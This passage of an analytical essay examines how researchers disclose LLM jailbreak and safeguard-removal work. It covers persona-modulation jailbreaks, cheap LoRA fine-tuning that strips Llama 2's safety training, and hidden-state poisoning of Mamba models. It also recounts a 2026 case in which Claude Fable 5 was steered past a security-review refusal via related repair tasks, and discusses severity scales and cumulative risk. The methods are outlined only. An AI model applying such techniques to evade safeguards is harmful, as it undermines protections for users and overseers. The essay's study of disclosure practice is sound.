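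For each paper, they recorded whether the researchers discussed ethics, mentioned possible misuse, reported telling the affected company first, and linked to working code. They checked the sections where these things usually appear and, if they found nothing there, searched the whole text for words such as "ethic", "disclose" and "contact".

Of the 80 papers reviewed, 41 contained no discussion of ethics. Only 37% mentioned misuse, and none reported coordinated disclosure. In 36% of the papers, readers could not get usable code because there was no link to it, or the link was broken or led to an empty page.

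The researchers' choice of models partly explains the lack of disclosure. Many attacked small models they had trained themselves, so they had nobody to warn. Others attacked BERT and RoBERTa, which Google and Meta released in 2018 and 2019. Lent and colleagues point out that both are still widely used, so the researchers could have told the companies, and that papers on newer OpenAI models didn't mention notifying anyone either. Some researchers may have notified a company without saying so in the paper.

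The survey is a better guide to related research than to jailbreaks. Its search terms did not include "jailbreak", and it excluded papers that had not been peer reviewed, while many jailbreak papers first appear without peer review. It also ends in 2024. The newer papers discussed below all contain some form of statement, so they can't show whether including one has become more common.

Researchers in the survey disagreed about whether their work carried any risk. Some wrote that nobody could misuse the defences they proposed, while another team warned that attackers might study its defence to get around it.

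Lent and colleagues recommend telling the affected companies 60 to 90 days before publication and saying in the paper that they were told. Their example is Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, who found a way to extract part of a hosted OpenAI model and published in 2024 only after the company had responded and reduced the risk. For open-weight models, Lent and colleagues say researchers should do their best to alert the developer or the site that hosts the weights. They also say researchers who withhold proof-of-concept code should explain why in the paper.

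The advice on open-weight models sensibly sets no waiting period. But one way it suggests reporting a problem is to open an "issue" on the model's GitHub or Hugging Face page. Anyone can normally read these issues, so a researcher who includes the details has published them. It would be safer to post only a request for a private contact.

Notifying companies also takes time. Reviewers like to see an attack tested on many models. The extra tests can run overnight, but someone has to write to each developer and handle the replies.

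### "The method is simple"

In *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026), researchers asked language models to find known flaws in old versions of plugins for WordPress, a program for running websites. They plan to publish all their code, data and prompts once a conference or journal accepts the paper. They acknowledge that the prompts could help attackers, but argue that this is a minor concern because the prompts consist of well-known structures and keywords.

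This is a good reason to release the prompts, since most people able to use them could have written something similar, but it is a weaker reason to release everything else. The models' output also included other possible flaws, which the researchers could not check thoroughly. They assumed that many of these were mistakes or no longer applied to current versions, and did not report them to the plugins' developers. A few may still be real, since even a simple prompt can find a serious flaw.

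*Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models* (Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester, 2026) argues that determined adversaries could have discovered its attack independently. The attack targets language models that use the Mamba design, which keep a running summary of what they have read, and makes them lose information from earlier in the text. The researchers released both the simplest versions of the attack and the code for an automated search that found others, using up to 100,000 queries per run. The simplest versions use ordinary language and adapt tricks from an existing public benchmark, so other people probably would have found them. Fewer attackers would have thought of the search or bothered to build it, so independent discovery is a better reason for publishing the simple attacks than for publishing the search code.

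### "Similar attacks are already public"

*GPTFUZZER* (2023) describes a tool that generates jailbreak prompts automatically. Its creators wrote that full transparency was necessary, that earlier papers had alluded to their methods, and that jailbreaks written by hand already worked well. They told the companies behind the hosted models before publishing, and offered the prompt templates only to researchers with a verified educational email address.

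Restricting the new templates made sense only if they gave attackers something that handwritten jailbreaks didn't. The templates probably did, because researchers usually publish a jailbreak when it beats earlier ones. Researchers who present an attack as a clear advance can't easily claim that attackers gain nothing from it.

*TurboFuzzLLM* (2025) also calls full disclosure essential but limits specific templates to verified researchers. The wording is so close to the earlier statement that the researchers may have adapted it. If they did, it is weak evidence of how they weighed the risks of their own attack.

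Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), who removed the safeguards from Meta's Llama 2, used the argument more carefully. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training from Llama 2-Chat 70B*, they considered the risk that someone might get hold of their modified model separately from the risk that someone might repeat their work.

The team judged the first risk, that its weights would leak, by what was already public. Other people had released uncensored versions of Llama 2, which answered the large majority of the harmful prompts the team tried. The team concluded that a leak would add little, but still decided not to share the weights outside the group. OpenAI later made a similar choice with its modified gpt-oss weights.

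The existence of public models didn't address the second risk, because the same method might work on later, more capable models. The team therefore withheld its training data and exact method, and published the general idea, the cost (under $200) and the results. It thought this was enough to persuade Meta and policymakers that safety training can't protect a model whose weights are public. That reason supports the choice, since policymakers don't need the exact method to understand that the safeguards can be removed for under $200. Arditi and colleagues, who released their code the following year, were also writing for scientists who would want to build on it.

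The comparison with public models was still incomplete. Lermen and colleagues gave two examples of public uncensored models. Judging by its name, one of these had only 7 billion parameters, while their own largest model had 70 billion. They compared how often the models refused but not how good the answers were, although they had noticed that their own larger models gave better answers. But they had good evidence of independent discovery, because another team had removed the safeguards from smaller models around the same time and published similar results, and neither team had known about the other.

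Some readers of the post thought even this was too much. One had found the same weakness and kept quiet, because they believed nobody should highlight a safety problem without offering a solution. Another said their team would take its results privately to politicians. If researchers followed the first reader's rule, they could never publish a weakness that has no fix, but a developer deciding whether to release its next model's weights needs to know about those weaknesses in particular. Telling politicians privately avoids this problem, but other scientists can't check the claim.

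### "Defenders need the code"

Le Mercier and colleagues released their full code, data and benchmark, mainly because they thought secrecy would leave developers unaware of a threat that adversaries could find anyway. They have since built a detector for documents containing the attack. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed attacks and false alarms, is 99.3%. Research on the attack therefore led to a defence, but the team would have had the code without publishing it. A detector built by someone who had only the public release would be better evidence that publication helps defenders.

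In their ethics statement, the researchers ask anyone who finds further weaknesses with their tools to follow coordinated disclosure, but they don't mention telling AI21 Labs or Nvidia, whose models they tested. With advance notice, either company could have added a detector to any service it runs. Defenders' need for the code is a reason to give it to them, but the researchers could have done that before releasing it to everyone else.

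### "The exact prompts would help attackers"

The most common compromise is to describe the method but withhold the prompts. *Scalable and Transferable Black-Box Jailbreaks for Language Models via Persona Modulation* (Shah, Feuillade–Montixi and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack that gets a model to adopt a personality willing to help with harmful requests, which raised the share of harmful replies from GPT-4 from 0.23% to 42.5%. The researchers told the models' developers before publishing. They described the main steps of the attack but withheld the specific prompts and details of how they had made them, because they wanted other researchers to understand the weakness without making the attack easy to repeat.

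The researchers estimated that writing a successful attack of this kind by hand takes between one and four hours. Readers might need longer, since they lack the researchers' experience. Withholding the prompts would therefore have delayed a competent attacker by perhaps a day and stopped many people who would only have pasted them in. That seems worthwhile for a hosted model, because the developers had been warned and could use the time.

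Withholding part of an attack protects less now, because a reader with a tool such as *Paper2Skill* may no longer need to rebuild the missing part themselves. *Paper2Skill* recommends that researchers review each item before release and decide whether to make it public or restrict access to it. Researchers who withhold only the prompts may also need to consider how much a language model could reconstruct from the rest of the paper.

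*ADVERSA*, by Harry Owiredu-Ashley, shows how hard it is to choose what to withhold. The study tested three hosted models in 15 conversations and got past the safeguards in four. Owiredu-Ashley withheld two of the five harmful goals, and withheld the exact prompts because they might help attackers without a matching benefit to research. But Owiredu-Ashley released the code, the conversation logs (presumably without the prompts) and a 70-billion-parameter model trained to write attacks.

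That attack-writing model is probably more useful to an attacker than four successful prompts, because it can keep writing new ones. Ordinary models are unreliable at writing them, and GPT-4 refused about 85% of such requests in early tests. Releasing the model may still give attackers little extra help, since uncensored models of the same size were already public and training this one took about ten hours on a single processor. The disclosure statement, however, concentrates on the prompts rather than the model.

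Owiredu-Ashley withheld the prompts and decided not to notify the three companies, two decisions that are hard to reconcile. If the exact wording would help an attacker, it would also help a company test its safeguards, and sending it privately would have taken little effort.

Maple and colleagues withheld more. They don't identify which attacks they used within each category, although every attack in their benchmark came from published research, practitioners' reports or other people's submissions. A tested shortlist can help attackers even when every attack on it is already public, because it would save them from sorting through hundreds of jailbreaks, many of which no longer work.

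They also treated every release as irreversible and judged it by the worst harm that could realistically follow, not the most likely one. This rule is reasonable for weapons, but applied to everything it would make almost any release look too dangerous, because somebody can usually imagine a bad enough case. As an exception, they expect to publish results for individual models once they can report the margins of error, because child-safety experts told them these results would help organisations that respond to child sexual exploitation.

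### Does the delay suit the flaw?

Researchers sometimes copy the timetable of coordinated disclosure without asking what the developer can do in that time. *TEMPLATEFUZZ* (2026) describes attacks that exploit the formatting that marks who is speaking in a conversation with a model. The researchers privately sent reports and suggested fixes to developers including Meta and Alibaba, waited three months, then published the general strategies but no harmful outputs.

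The researchers say the three-month delay was to allow time for repairs, but they name Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, which people had been downloading for a year or more. Those copies could not be repaired in that time. Companies that run these models for customers could perhaps block the attack in their own software, so they would have been worth telling too. The researchers also briefly tried the attack on a few commercial models, for which a delay is much easier to justify.

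*Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (2026) describes flaws in software that lets AI agents make payments. The researchers notified three organisations on 6 July and published an outline, but withheld the working exploits and the exact locations of the flaws until 4 October, 90 days later, after which they planned to release everything. Both the temporary withholding and the planned release follow from the fact that ordinary patches could fix the flaws.

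Even so, the process depended on how the recipients responded. Google's reward programme for open-source software declined the reports about its payment protocol because they fell into a low-priority tier, and the other two organisations had not responded when the paper came out. The researchers filed the Google reports separately as security advisories on GitHub. The deadline still protected users a little, because anyone who did read the reports had three months to act on them.

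### What conferences require

Researchers who withhold code make it harder for others to check their results. If a paper reports an attack success rate of 90% and nobody else can run the attack, a mistake in the scoring may go unnoticed. Conferences have responded by asking researchers to be more open and, less consistently, to pay more attention to ethics.

USENIX Security, a leading computer security conference, required researchers to share their code and data with reviewers when they submitted a paper for 2026, or to explain why they couldn't. Under its *Ethics and open science policy*, USENIX would reject even an accepted paper if the researchers didn't share their code and data publicly and permanently. The call for code and data allowed exceptions for good reasons, including ethical concerns about exploits for unpatched flaws, but researchers still had to share the rest.

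Every 2026 submission also needed an ethics analysis. *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (2025), written to help researchers prepare one, explains that the analysis had to be on a separate page and consider everyone the work might affect. It warns that publishing tools and methods can itself help malicious people.

For the 2027 conference, USENIX strongly encourages an ethics appendix but no longer requires one. It still requires an appendix on sharing code and data, and now lists "adversarial risk" among the reasons for not making something public. Researchers therefore have to explain withholding an attack but may not have to explain releasing one, which gives a jailbreak team short on time a small incentive to publish everything. Reviewers still judge the ethics of every paper and can ask for more information or reject it.

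Conference rules let researchers withhold more than some of them do. *Automated jailbreak attack targeting multiple defense strategies* (2026) comes with code, experimental logs and a database of attack prompts, and cites the open science policy of ACM CCS, another leading security conference. But the 2026 template for ACM CCS papers accepts "deployment risks if adversarial methods are released prematurely" as a reason not to share. It encourages researchers to provide partial or redacted material instead, so the policy alone can't justify the full release.

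The researchers encrypted some of the material but printed the password in the paper's appendix. This is a reasonable precaution while only reviewers can read the paper. Once the paper is online, the encryption keeps out only people who find the files but not the paper.

Researchers can let reviewers check an attack without releasing it to the public. USENIX asks them to submit even material they don't intend to publish, if they can, and requires reviewers to keep it confidential. It also lets researchers request an embargo. A paper accepted in the first round for 2027 would normally appear soon after mid-January, but an embargo would hold it until the conference opens on 11 August. The delay gives a company plenty of time to block a jailbreak of a hosted model. Confidential review doesn't help people who want to build on the work later, though, because they never see the withheld material.

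### Access on request

Some researchers try to solve that problem by sharing the sensitive material on request. *GPTFUZZER* asks for a verified educational address, and *TurboFuzzLLM* promises templates to "verified researchers". Owiredu-Ashley invites requests for the full material from people who want to repeat the study. Lermen and colleagues offered their collection of harmful test questions on request but kept the modified weights private.

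The main advantage of sharing prompts only on request is that asking takes effort and usually means giving a name. In the earlier example of a thousand would-be attackers, most of those who gained from ready-to-paste prompts were novices. Few of them would write to a stranger at a university and explain why they wanted the prompts, so access on request should prevent most of that gain.

Requiring an educational email address is much less effective against a determined attacker. The address shows that someone studies or works at a university, and a large university has tens of thousands of such people. It doesn't show what they want the material for or whether they will store it safely. Anyone who receives a file can pass it on, and the researcher can't get it back. The requirement may also exclude people with a good reason to ask, such as an independent researcher or an engineer at a small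 company that relies on the model.

Researchers also apply their own rules informally. In the comments under the Llama 2 post, someone who appears to be from the team asked whether a reader had a background in studying how models work, then offered the reader access for that kind of research on the modified model. It isn't clear whether the offer included the weights, which the team had said it would not share. If it did, a short exchange of comments was enough to get an exception to that policy.

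Maple and colleagues have a more formal arrangement. MLCommons, the industry group behind their benchmark, keeps the prompts, replies, human ratings and scores, and lets authorised auditors and trusted researchers examine them under controlled conditions. An organisation can keep answering requests after the original researchers have changed jobs. Maple and colleagues also suggest secure stores of evidence and third-party checks, so that nobody has to rely on a developer's own account of a result. But so far they mention only one review of the attack code, by a member of MLCommons. Outsiders will have more reason to trust the results when someone without a stake in the benchmark has checked them.

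There seem to be no published figures on how many people request restricted material, how many get it, or how often it leaks. Researchers could easily collect these by logging requests and reporting the totals a year later. They could also say in advance when the restriction will end. For a jailbreak of a hosted model, it might end once the company has retired the model and the attack no longer works on its successors. A date is harder to set for safeguard removal, because the method may keep working on new models.

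## How is existing availability counted when a jailbreak is scored?

Anthropic has proposed a severity scale that gives a jailbreak the lowest level if it adds nothing to existing tools, regardless of its other characteristics. It made the proposal after disagreeing with the US government in June 2026 about a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5. The public lost access to the model for almost three weeks. Much of the dispute was about whether the jailbreak gave attackers anything they couldn't already get from other models.

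### The Claude Fable 5 episode

Anthropic released two models on 9 June. Claude Mythos 5, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, went only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work. Claude Fable 5 was the same underlying model with much stronger safeguards, and anyone could use it. Anthropic set Fable 5's filters to block many requests that were probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones would get through.

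Within days, researchers at Amazon reported a way past the safeguards. Anthropic sent a copy of their paper to Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, and she describes it in the company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems, but they got it to do closely related repair work and turned the results, partly by hand, into scripts for testing the repairs. According to Anthropic, in one case the model also wrote code that demonstrated how to exploit a flaw.

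On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter placing export controls on both models. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's summary, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic now needed a licence before giving access to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

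Officials described the jailbreak as very serious. SOFX's *Fable 5 Jailbreak Dispute Triggers First U.S. Export Ban* reports that David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, wrote that a trusted partner had found a way to reach the unrestricted hacking abilities of Mythos through Fable 5. Sacks added that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had declined to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Officials attributed the discovery to Amazon and five other companies, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* recounts that a White House official told Politico the export controls were "a last resort".

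In a reply the same day, Anthropic said that it had seen the technique find only a few minor flaws, all already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. A source close to the company told Fox Business that officials had given no details in their first call and had asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 within 90 minutes. The source denied that Anthropic had ever refused to fix anything.

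The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless programming requests more often than before. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris argued that defenders would now lose time to false alarms while attackers could carry on with open-weight and foreign models.

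### Could weaker models do the same?

While the controls were in force, Anthropic tested whether less capable models could match the results in Amazon's report. It found that many of them, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. All eight models that Anthropic tried on the exploit demonstration reproduced it, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Kimi K2.7's result matters most to the "already public" argument because nobody can recall the downloaded copies.

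Anthropic ran these tests itself while it was trying to get the controls lifted, so it had an interest in the results. It named the models but didn't publish the instructions it gave them or how many attempts they needed.

Outside support for the findings is weaker than it looks. In an open letter against the controls, quoted in CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, dozens of security experts wrote that other models, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi, could reproduce the reported results. But Moussouris, who also signed, said that her colleagues had not yet read Amazon's paper and that she believed she was the only outside expert who had. She did reach the same conclusion as Anthropic, and she told a journalist quoted by Willison (2026) that the company wasn't paying her.

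The officials were also defending a decision they had made. Senator Mark Warner, who supports export controls on AI in some circumstances, questioned whether objective security concerns had driven it. On 26 June, *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, described the severity of the jailbreak as still contested.

Even if Anthropic's tests were faultless, they would settle only part of the dispute. They indicate that attackers would have gained nothing from the specific results in Amazon's report, but the officials were worried about what else the technique might unlock. Testing a jailbreak on known and planted flaws is responsible because it produces little that an attacker could use, but weaker models are also more likely to find such flaws. To learn whether the technique gave access to abilities that only Mythos had, somebody would have to try it on flaws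 that Kimi K2.7 and the other models can't find.

Anthropic says that the technique exposed no such abilities, but it doesn't describe a test of this kind. It also reports that CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, tested the old and new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong. That assessment is reassuring about the safeguards in general, since it comes from the department that imposed the controls, but the public has only Anthropic's account of it.

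### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic blamed part of the trouble on the lack of an agreed way to describe how bad a jailbreak is. In early July it published a preliminary draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies. The levels run from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak's level depends on its scores on four axes.

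- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools and information they already have. The top score of 4 is for output at the level of an expert, or output that greatly speeds up experts' work, with severe consequences if someone misuses it. The score is lower if much of the output is wrong and only an expert could pick out the useful parts.
- **Breadth** is how many targets or kinds of attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on a single software flaw scores 0.
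- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack, once they know the technique. The skill in question is skill with language models, since knowledge of hacking comes under capability gain.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique. One that is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be, gets the full score. One that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, scores 0.

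The scorer scores capability gain first. If it is zero, the jailbreak is CJS-0 and the scoring stops. Otherwise the scorer adds up the four scores, and the total determines an initial level.

Reviewers may raise the initial level but may not lower it. They might raise it if the model revealed a serious new flaw in widely used software, if nobody can fix the jailbreak soon, or if attackers could combine it with another one. Anthropic doesn't explain whether reviewers may raise the level of a jailbreak that scored zero at the first step.

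Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, describes two of Anthropic's examples from opposite ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safeguards for many kinds of attack is rated CJS-4. A jailbreak that produces a database attack that any beginner could copy from a common tutorial is rated CJS-0.

If Anthropic is right about the weaker models, Amazon's finding would presumably score zero for capability gain and also end up at CJS-0, the lowest level. Readers should know that Anthropic wrote the scale just after losing the use of its best models over such a jailbreak. The scale may still be a good one, and Amazon helped draft it.

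### Log4Shell in 2021 and now

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in Log4j, a free program that much other software uses to record its activity. The flaw became public in December 2021 and let attackers run their own code on other people's computers.

Suppose someone had jailbroken a language model in December 2021 and got it to find Log4Shell when no other tool or model could. The capability gain would have been high, because the attacker would have gained a way into an enormous number of computers. If someone jailbreaks a present-day model and it finds the same flaw, the capability gain is zero, because every scanner already detects Log4Shell. The scoring stops there, and the jailbreak is CJS-0. The model does the same thing in both cases, so the level falls only because the baseline has changed.

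For this task, the value of the best public alternative (b in the formula for added uplift) was almost zero in 2021 and is now as high as the value of the unlocked model (v). A severity level therefore needs a date, like any other assessment of marginal risk. The rule against lowering a level presumably applies only within a single assessment, because otherwise a jailbreak scored in 2021 could never drop to zero.

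Anthropic uses the same baseline to decide what Fable 5's filters should block. The filters are meant to stop Fable 5 from finding flaws that other widely available models can't easily find. Finding flaws that other models can find counts as low risk, but the filters still block a large share of these requests as a precaution. If Anthropic keeps to this principle, the filters should allow more as open-weight models improve.

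The scale does not score different kinds of attacker separately. Anthropic's main question about capability gain is whether the output helps experts "and not only novices", so a jailbreak that helps only novices will tend to score low. That makes sense if the worst attacks need experts, but a low score could hide a real gain for people of intermediate skill.

### Why "already public" can raise the score

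A jailbreak scores lower on capability gain if the capability it unlocks is already public, but higher on discoverability, and so higher in total, if the technique is already public. Someone who defends a jailbreak as "nothing new" could therefore be giving a reason for a lower score or a higher one, depending on whether they mean the capability or the technique.

A public technique gets a higher score because a company deciding how quickly to fix a jailbreak wants to know how much danger its model is in, and the danger is greater if everyone has the technique. In the "already public" argument, a known technique is a reason to worry less because the argument is about whether a researcher should publish. That decision depends on how much the publication would add, which is nothing if everyone already has the technique.

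| What is already public? | Effect on the severity score | Effect on what a publication adds |
|---|---|---|
| The capability | Lowers it, to CJS-0 if other tools fully match the jailbreak | Lowers it, to nothing if other tools fully match the jailbreak |
| The technique | Raises it, unless the capability gain is zero | Lowers it, to nothing if attackers already have the technique |

The age of the techniques in *ADVERSA* was therefore a poor reason not to notify the three developers. If the jailbreaks unlocked anything dangerous, the developers needed to act sooner because the techniques were old.

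### What a proof of concept does to each axis

Publishing a proof of concept has the largest effect on discoverability. A jailbreak that took months of specialist work and that only its finder knows about would go from 0 to the full discoverability score in a day.

Ease of weaponization may rise too, especially if the researcher releases working prompts. The effect on the score depends on whether the scorer assumes that an attacker who knows the technique also has the prompts, and Anthropic doesn't specify whether to assume this.

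Publishing a technique doesn't change which tasks it works on, so in principle its breadth stays the same. But many more people will try it on other tasks once it is public, and the scorer may learn that it is broader than the researcher thought.

Capability gain doesn't rise either, since it depends on how the unlocked model compares with existing tools. The example below shows the combined effect for an invented jailbreak of moderate value, assuming all four axes run from 0 to 4.

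| Axis | Kept private | Method described | Prompts released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Breadth | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Ease of weaponization | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Discoverability | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 5 | 9 | 11 |

If the capability gain were 0 instead of 2, the jailbreak would be CJS-0 in all three columns, so publishing the prompts would not change its level. This scoring rule applies the "already public" argument, which is sound when public tools fully match what the jailbreak unlocks.

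The scale deals less well with jailbreaks that public tools almost match. Suppose one jailbreak scores 1 for capability gain and 4 on everything else, for a total of 13. Another gives attackers expert help with many kinds of attack and is easy to use, but hardly anyone knows about it, so it scores 4 on the first three axes and 1 for discoverability, which also totals 13. The formula for added uplift multiplies by the difference between v and b, so a small capability gain would keep the whole result small. On Anthropic's scale, the other three scores can outweigh a small capability gain, and reviewers aren't allowed to correct the level downwards. The level can therefore depend heavily on whether the scorer gives capability gain a 0 or a 1, which is hard to judge when public models are nearly as good as the jailbroken one.

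The treatment of confidential reports is also questionable. If a trusted researcher finds a jailbreak and keeps it secret, it can score 0 for discoverability, even though someone else might find it next week. A scorer could instead treat an easy-to-find jailbreak as if it were already public, but Anthropic doesn't say which approach should take priority. If confidentiality takes priority, the same jailbreak gets a lower score when a researcher reports it privately, and the company has less reason to act quickly. Scoring discoverability by how hard the jailbreak would be for someone else to find would avoid this.

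Publishing a harmful output could lower the jailbreak's score. Suppose a jailbroken model finds a new software flaw and the researcher publishes the flaw along with the jailbreak. Once scanners can detect the flaw, finding it again is no capability gain, as with Log4Shell. But attackers are better off because they know about a flaw that many people haven't yet repaired. The scorer would need to judge the jailbreak against what attackers had before publication.

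### The four axes proposed by CNAS

CNAS published a proposal four days before Anthropic's first outline. Under it, the US government would judge jailbreaks on four axes, which overlap a good deal with Anthropic's.

| What the scorer judges | Anthropic's draft | CNAS |
|---|---|---|
| How much attackers gain | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| How many tasks the technique works on | Breadth (hacking only) | Universality (any subject) |
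| How long a piece of work the model will do | No separate axis | Depth |
| How much effort the technique takes to use | Ease of weaponization | Partly under diffusion |
| Who can get the technique | Discoverability | Diffusion |

CNAS counts existing availability under "unlocks", a scale that runs from minor or already available capabilities to severe harms that would otherwise be out of reach. A jailbreak therefore rates as less severe on this scale too if the capability it unlocks is already public, but as more severe under "diffusion" if the technique is public. CNAS doesn't give a formula for combining the four judgements, or a rule for ending the assessment when attackers gain nothing new.

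It is also useful to score a jailbreak's depth, meaning whether it works for a single reply, a whole conversation, or a long task that the model carries out largely by itself. According to CNAS, Fable 5's model card reports that AISI jailbroke the model for single replies within hours but took days to extend the attack to longer agentic work. Depth also affects the comparison with public models. Zhu and colleagues found that a model without refusals can answer single questions well and still lose much of its ability on a longer task, so an open-weight model might match a jailbroken one on single replies but not on long tasks, or the reverse.

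CNAS also distinguishes published techniques from published prompts, and treats the prompts as more widespread. On Anthropic's scale, a public technique already gets the full score for discoverability, so releasing the prompts can only affect the score for ease of weaponization. CNAS's distinction is closer to the choice researchers face between describing an attack and releasing everything needed to run it.

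The larger difference is who does the scoring. CNAS wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to receive reports of jailbreaks, reproduce them and test them on models from across the industry. In the Fable 5 dispute, the comparison with weaker models would then have come from someone other than the company selling Fable 5. CNAS also wants the two agencies to authorise public disclosure, which could give the government a say over what researchers publish.

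### Criticism, and what has happened since

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* calls Anthropic's four criteria a solid foundation but expects them to repeat the failings of CVSS, the common severity scale for software flaws. Organisations used CVSS scores for years to decide which flaws to fix first, although the base score doesn't reflect whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether attackers can reach the affected system. The newsletter cites research that found choosing fixes by CVSS score alone was no better than choosing at random.

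Its main criticism is that the new scale ignores where the model is in use. The same jailbreak might make a customer service chatbot say something embarrassing, or make an AI agent damage systems that a company depends on. This omission also weakens the comparison with public models. A downloaded model may be as capable as the company's agent, but it doesn't have the agent's passwords or access to the company's files. An attacker who jailbreaks the agent gains that access, which no open-weight model can provide, and a scorer who compared only the two models' abilities would miss this difference.

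Resilient Cyber also doubts that people will trust a scale owned by the companies whose models it rates. It would prefer an independent body, and suggests that OWASP, a non-profit that sets security standards, could take over the work as part of AIVSS, its scoring system for flaws in AI. The newsletter's writer discloses being a founding member of AIVSS. The concern about ownership is still fair, especially for capability gain, because the developer usually has the best access to its model and a clear interest in finding that other models can do the same.

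Anthropic doesn't seem to have revised the scale since, and in late November 2026 its page still described the scale as an early draft. There is no sign that another company or a government has adopted it. Anthropic has said it intends to use the scale to decide how quickly it responds to new jailbreaks of its own models.

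## Does the argument hold if every researcher uses it?

The severity scales and the formula for added uplift assess one jailbreak or one publication at a time. A researcher can apply them and correctly find that a release adds almost nothing. But many researchers face the same decision, and each compares their own release with what the others have already published, so the total uplift can be much larger than any of them expected.

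### "Somebody else will publish it anyway"

Suppose three teams find the same jailbreak in the same month, and each knows about the other two. Each team reasons that attackers will get the jailbreak whether or not it publishes, so all three publish. Each is right that attackers would have got the jailbreak without its paper, but they might not have got it if all three teams had waited for a fix.

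Shevlane and Dafoe want researchers to ignore what other teams would publish and ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" They also reject the excuse that a paper adds only a little to the existing literature, which rules out much of the "already public" argument. They still consider whether attackers would find the method themselves or learn it from other attackers, because no rule for researchers would prevent that.

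Courts have dealt with a similar problem. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler et al., 2025) describes a worker who worked at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mining company could say that its failure to protect the worker made no difference, because exposure at the other four would have caused the cancer anyway. Courts in some jurisdictions would hold all five companies liable.

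Each contributor's marginal risk can also look small when the total risk is very large. A commenter on the blog post *marginal risk is bs* suggested that with three to ten leading AI developers, each one's marginal risk should be only three to ten times smaller than the total. The post's author replied with an example of three developers who are each independently 80% likely to cause a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is then 99.2%, and if one developer stops, it is still 96%. Each developer can truthfully report a marginal risk of 3.2 percentage points, about a thirtieth of the total.

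The best reply to Shevlane and Dafoe is that a researcher controls only their own paper. If a technique is already in a dozen free tools, no rule can withdraw it, and withholding another description may only inconvenience defenders. Their exclusion seems right for future publications but too strict for past ones. A researcher can reasonably count an earlier release if it contains the same material and reached the same people, so an outline in a workshop paper doesn't make a working tool redundant.

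A guess that another team will publish is a much weaker justification, partly because the researcher can ask that team to wait. If the other team refuses and has fixed a date, withholding the same material protects people only until then, and the researcher can fairly take that into account. Even then, similar statements in *GPTFUZZER* and *TurboFuzzLLM* suggest that a weak justification in one paper may reappear in the next.

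### Ten releases that each add 5%

Once a release is public, it becomes part of the baseline for the next one. Suppose attackers' abilities start at 100 on some scale and each of ten releases raises them by 5%. The first release raises them to 105, the second to 110.25, and the tenth to about 163. Each researcher reports an increase of only 5%, but the total increase is about 63%.

Each release also adds more than the last, so the tenth adds 7.8 points, compared with 5 for the first, although both are 5% increases. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating increases in absolute terms because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks.

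Whether a limit has any effect depends on its baseline. A limit of 20% above the original level of 100 stops the fourth release, but a limit of 20% above the level just before each release never stops any of them.

Methods for removing safeguards have developed in roughly this way. Each improved modestly on the one before, but together they add up to a large change, from the fine-tuning project of Lermen and colleagues in 2023 to Heretic's single command in 2025. Nobody has shown that harm has increased by a similar amount.

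Several groups have made this objection to marginal risk. Bengio and colleagues warn in the 2026 International AI Safety Report that small increases in risk from successive open-weight releases can add up to a substantial one, even if each looks acceptable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) calls this a "boiling frog" dynamic, in which risk rises unnoticed across the industry. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it a slippery slope. It also objects to comparing a new model with every model already available, because some widely available models lack sufficient safeguards and can already cause significant harm.

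However, the increases compound only if each release adds something. The objection is therefore a serious problem for researchers who say that their release adds little, but not for those who can show that it adds nothing. Showing this is difficult, because a small test that finds no clear difference between two models could easily miss a gain of 5%.

Using the original baseline also doesn't undo earlier releases, so a researcher who withholds the tenth release leaves attackers at 155, not 100. The original baseline is better for showing how much risk has built up than for deciding about one paper, and a researcher can report both comparisons with little extra work. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* similarly recommends that AI developers specify whether their baseline includes existing AI models, and that they prepare to reduce the total risk before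 it becomes unacceptable.

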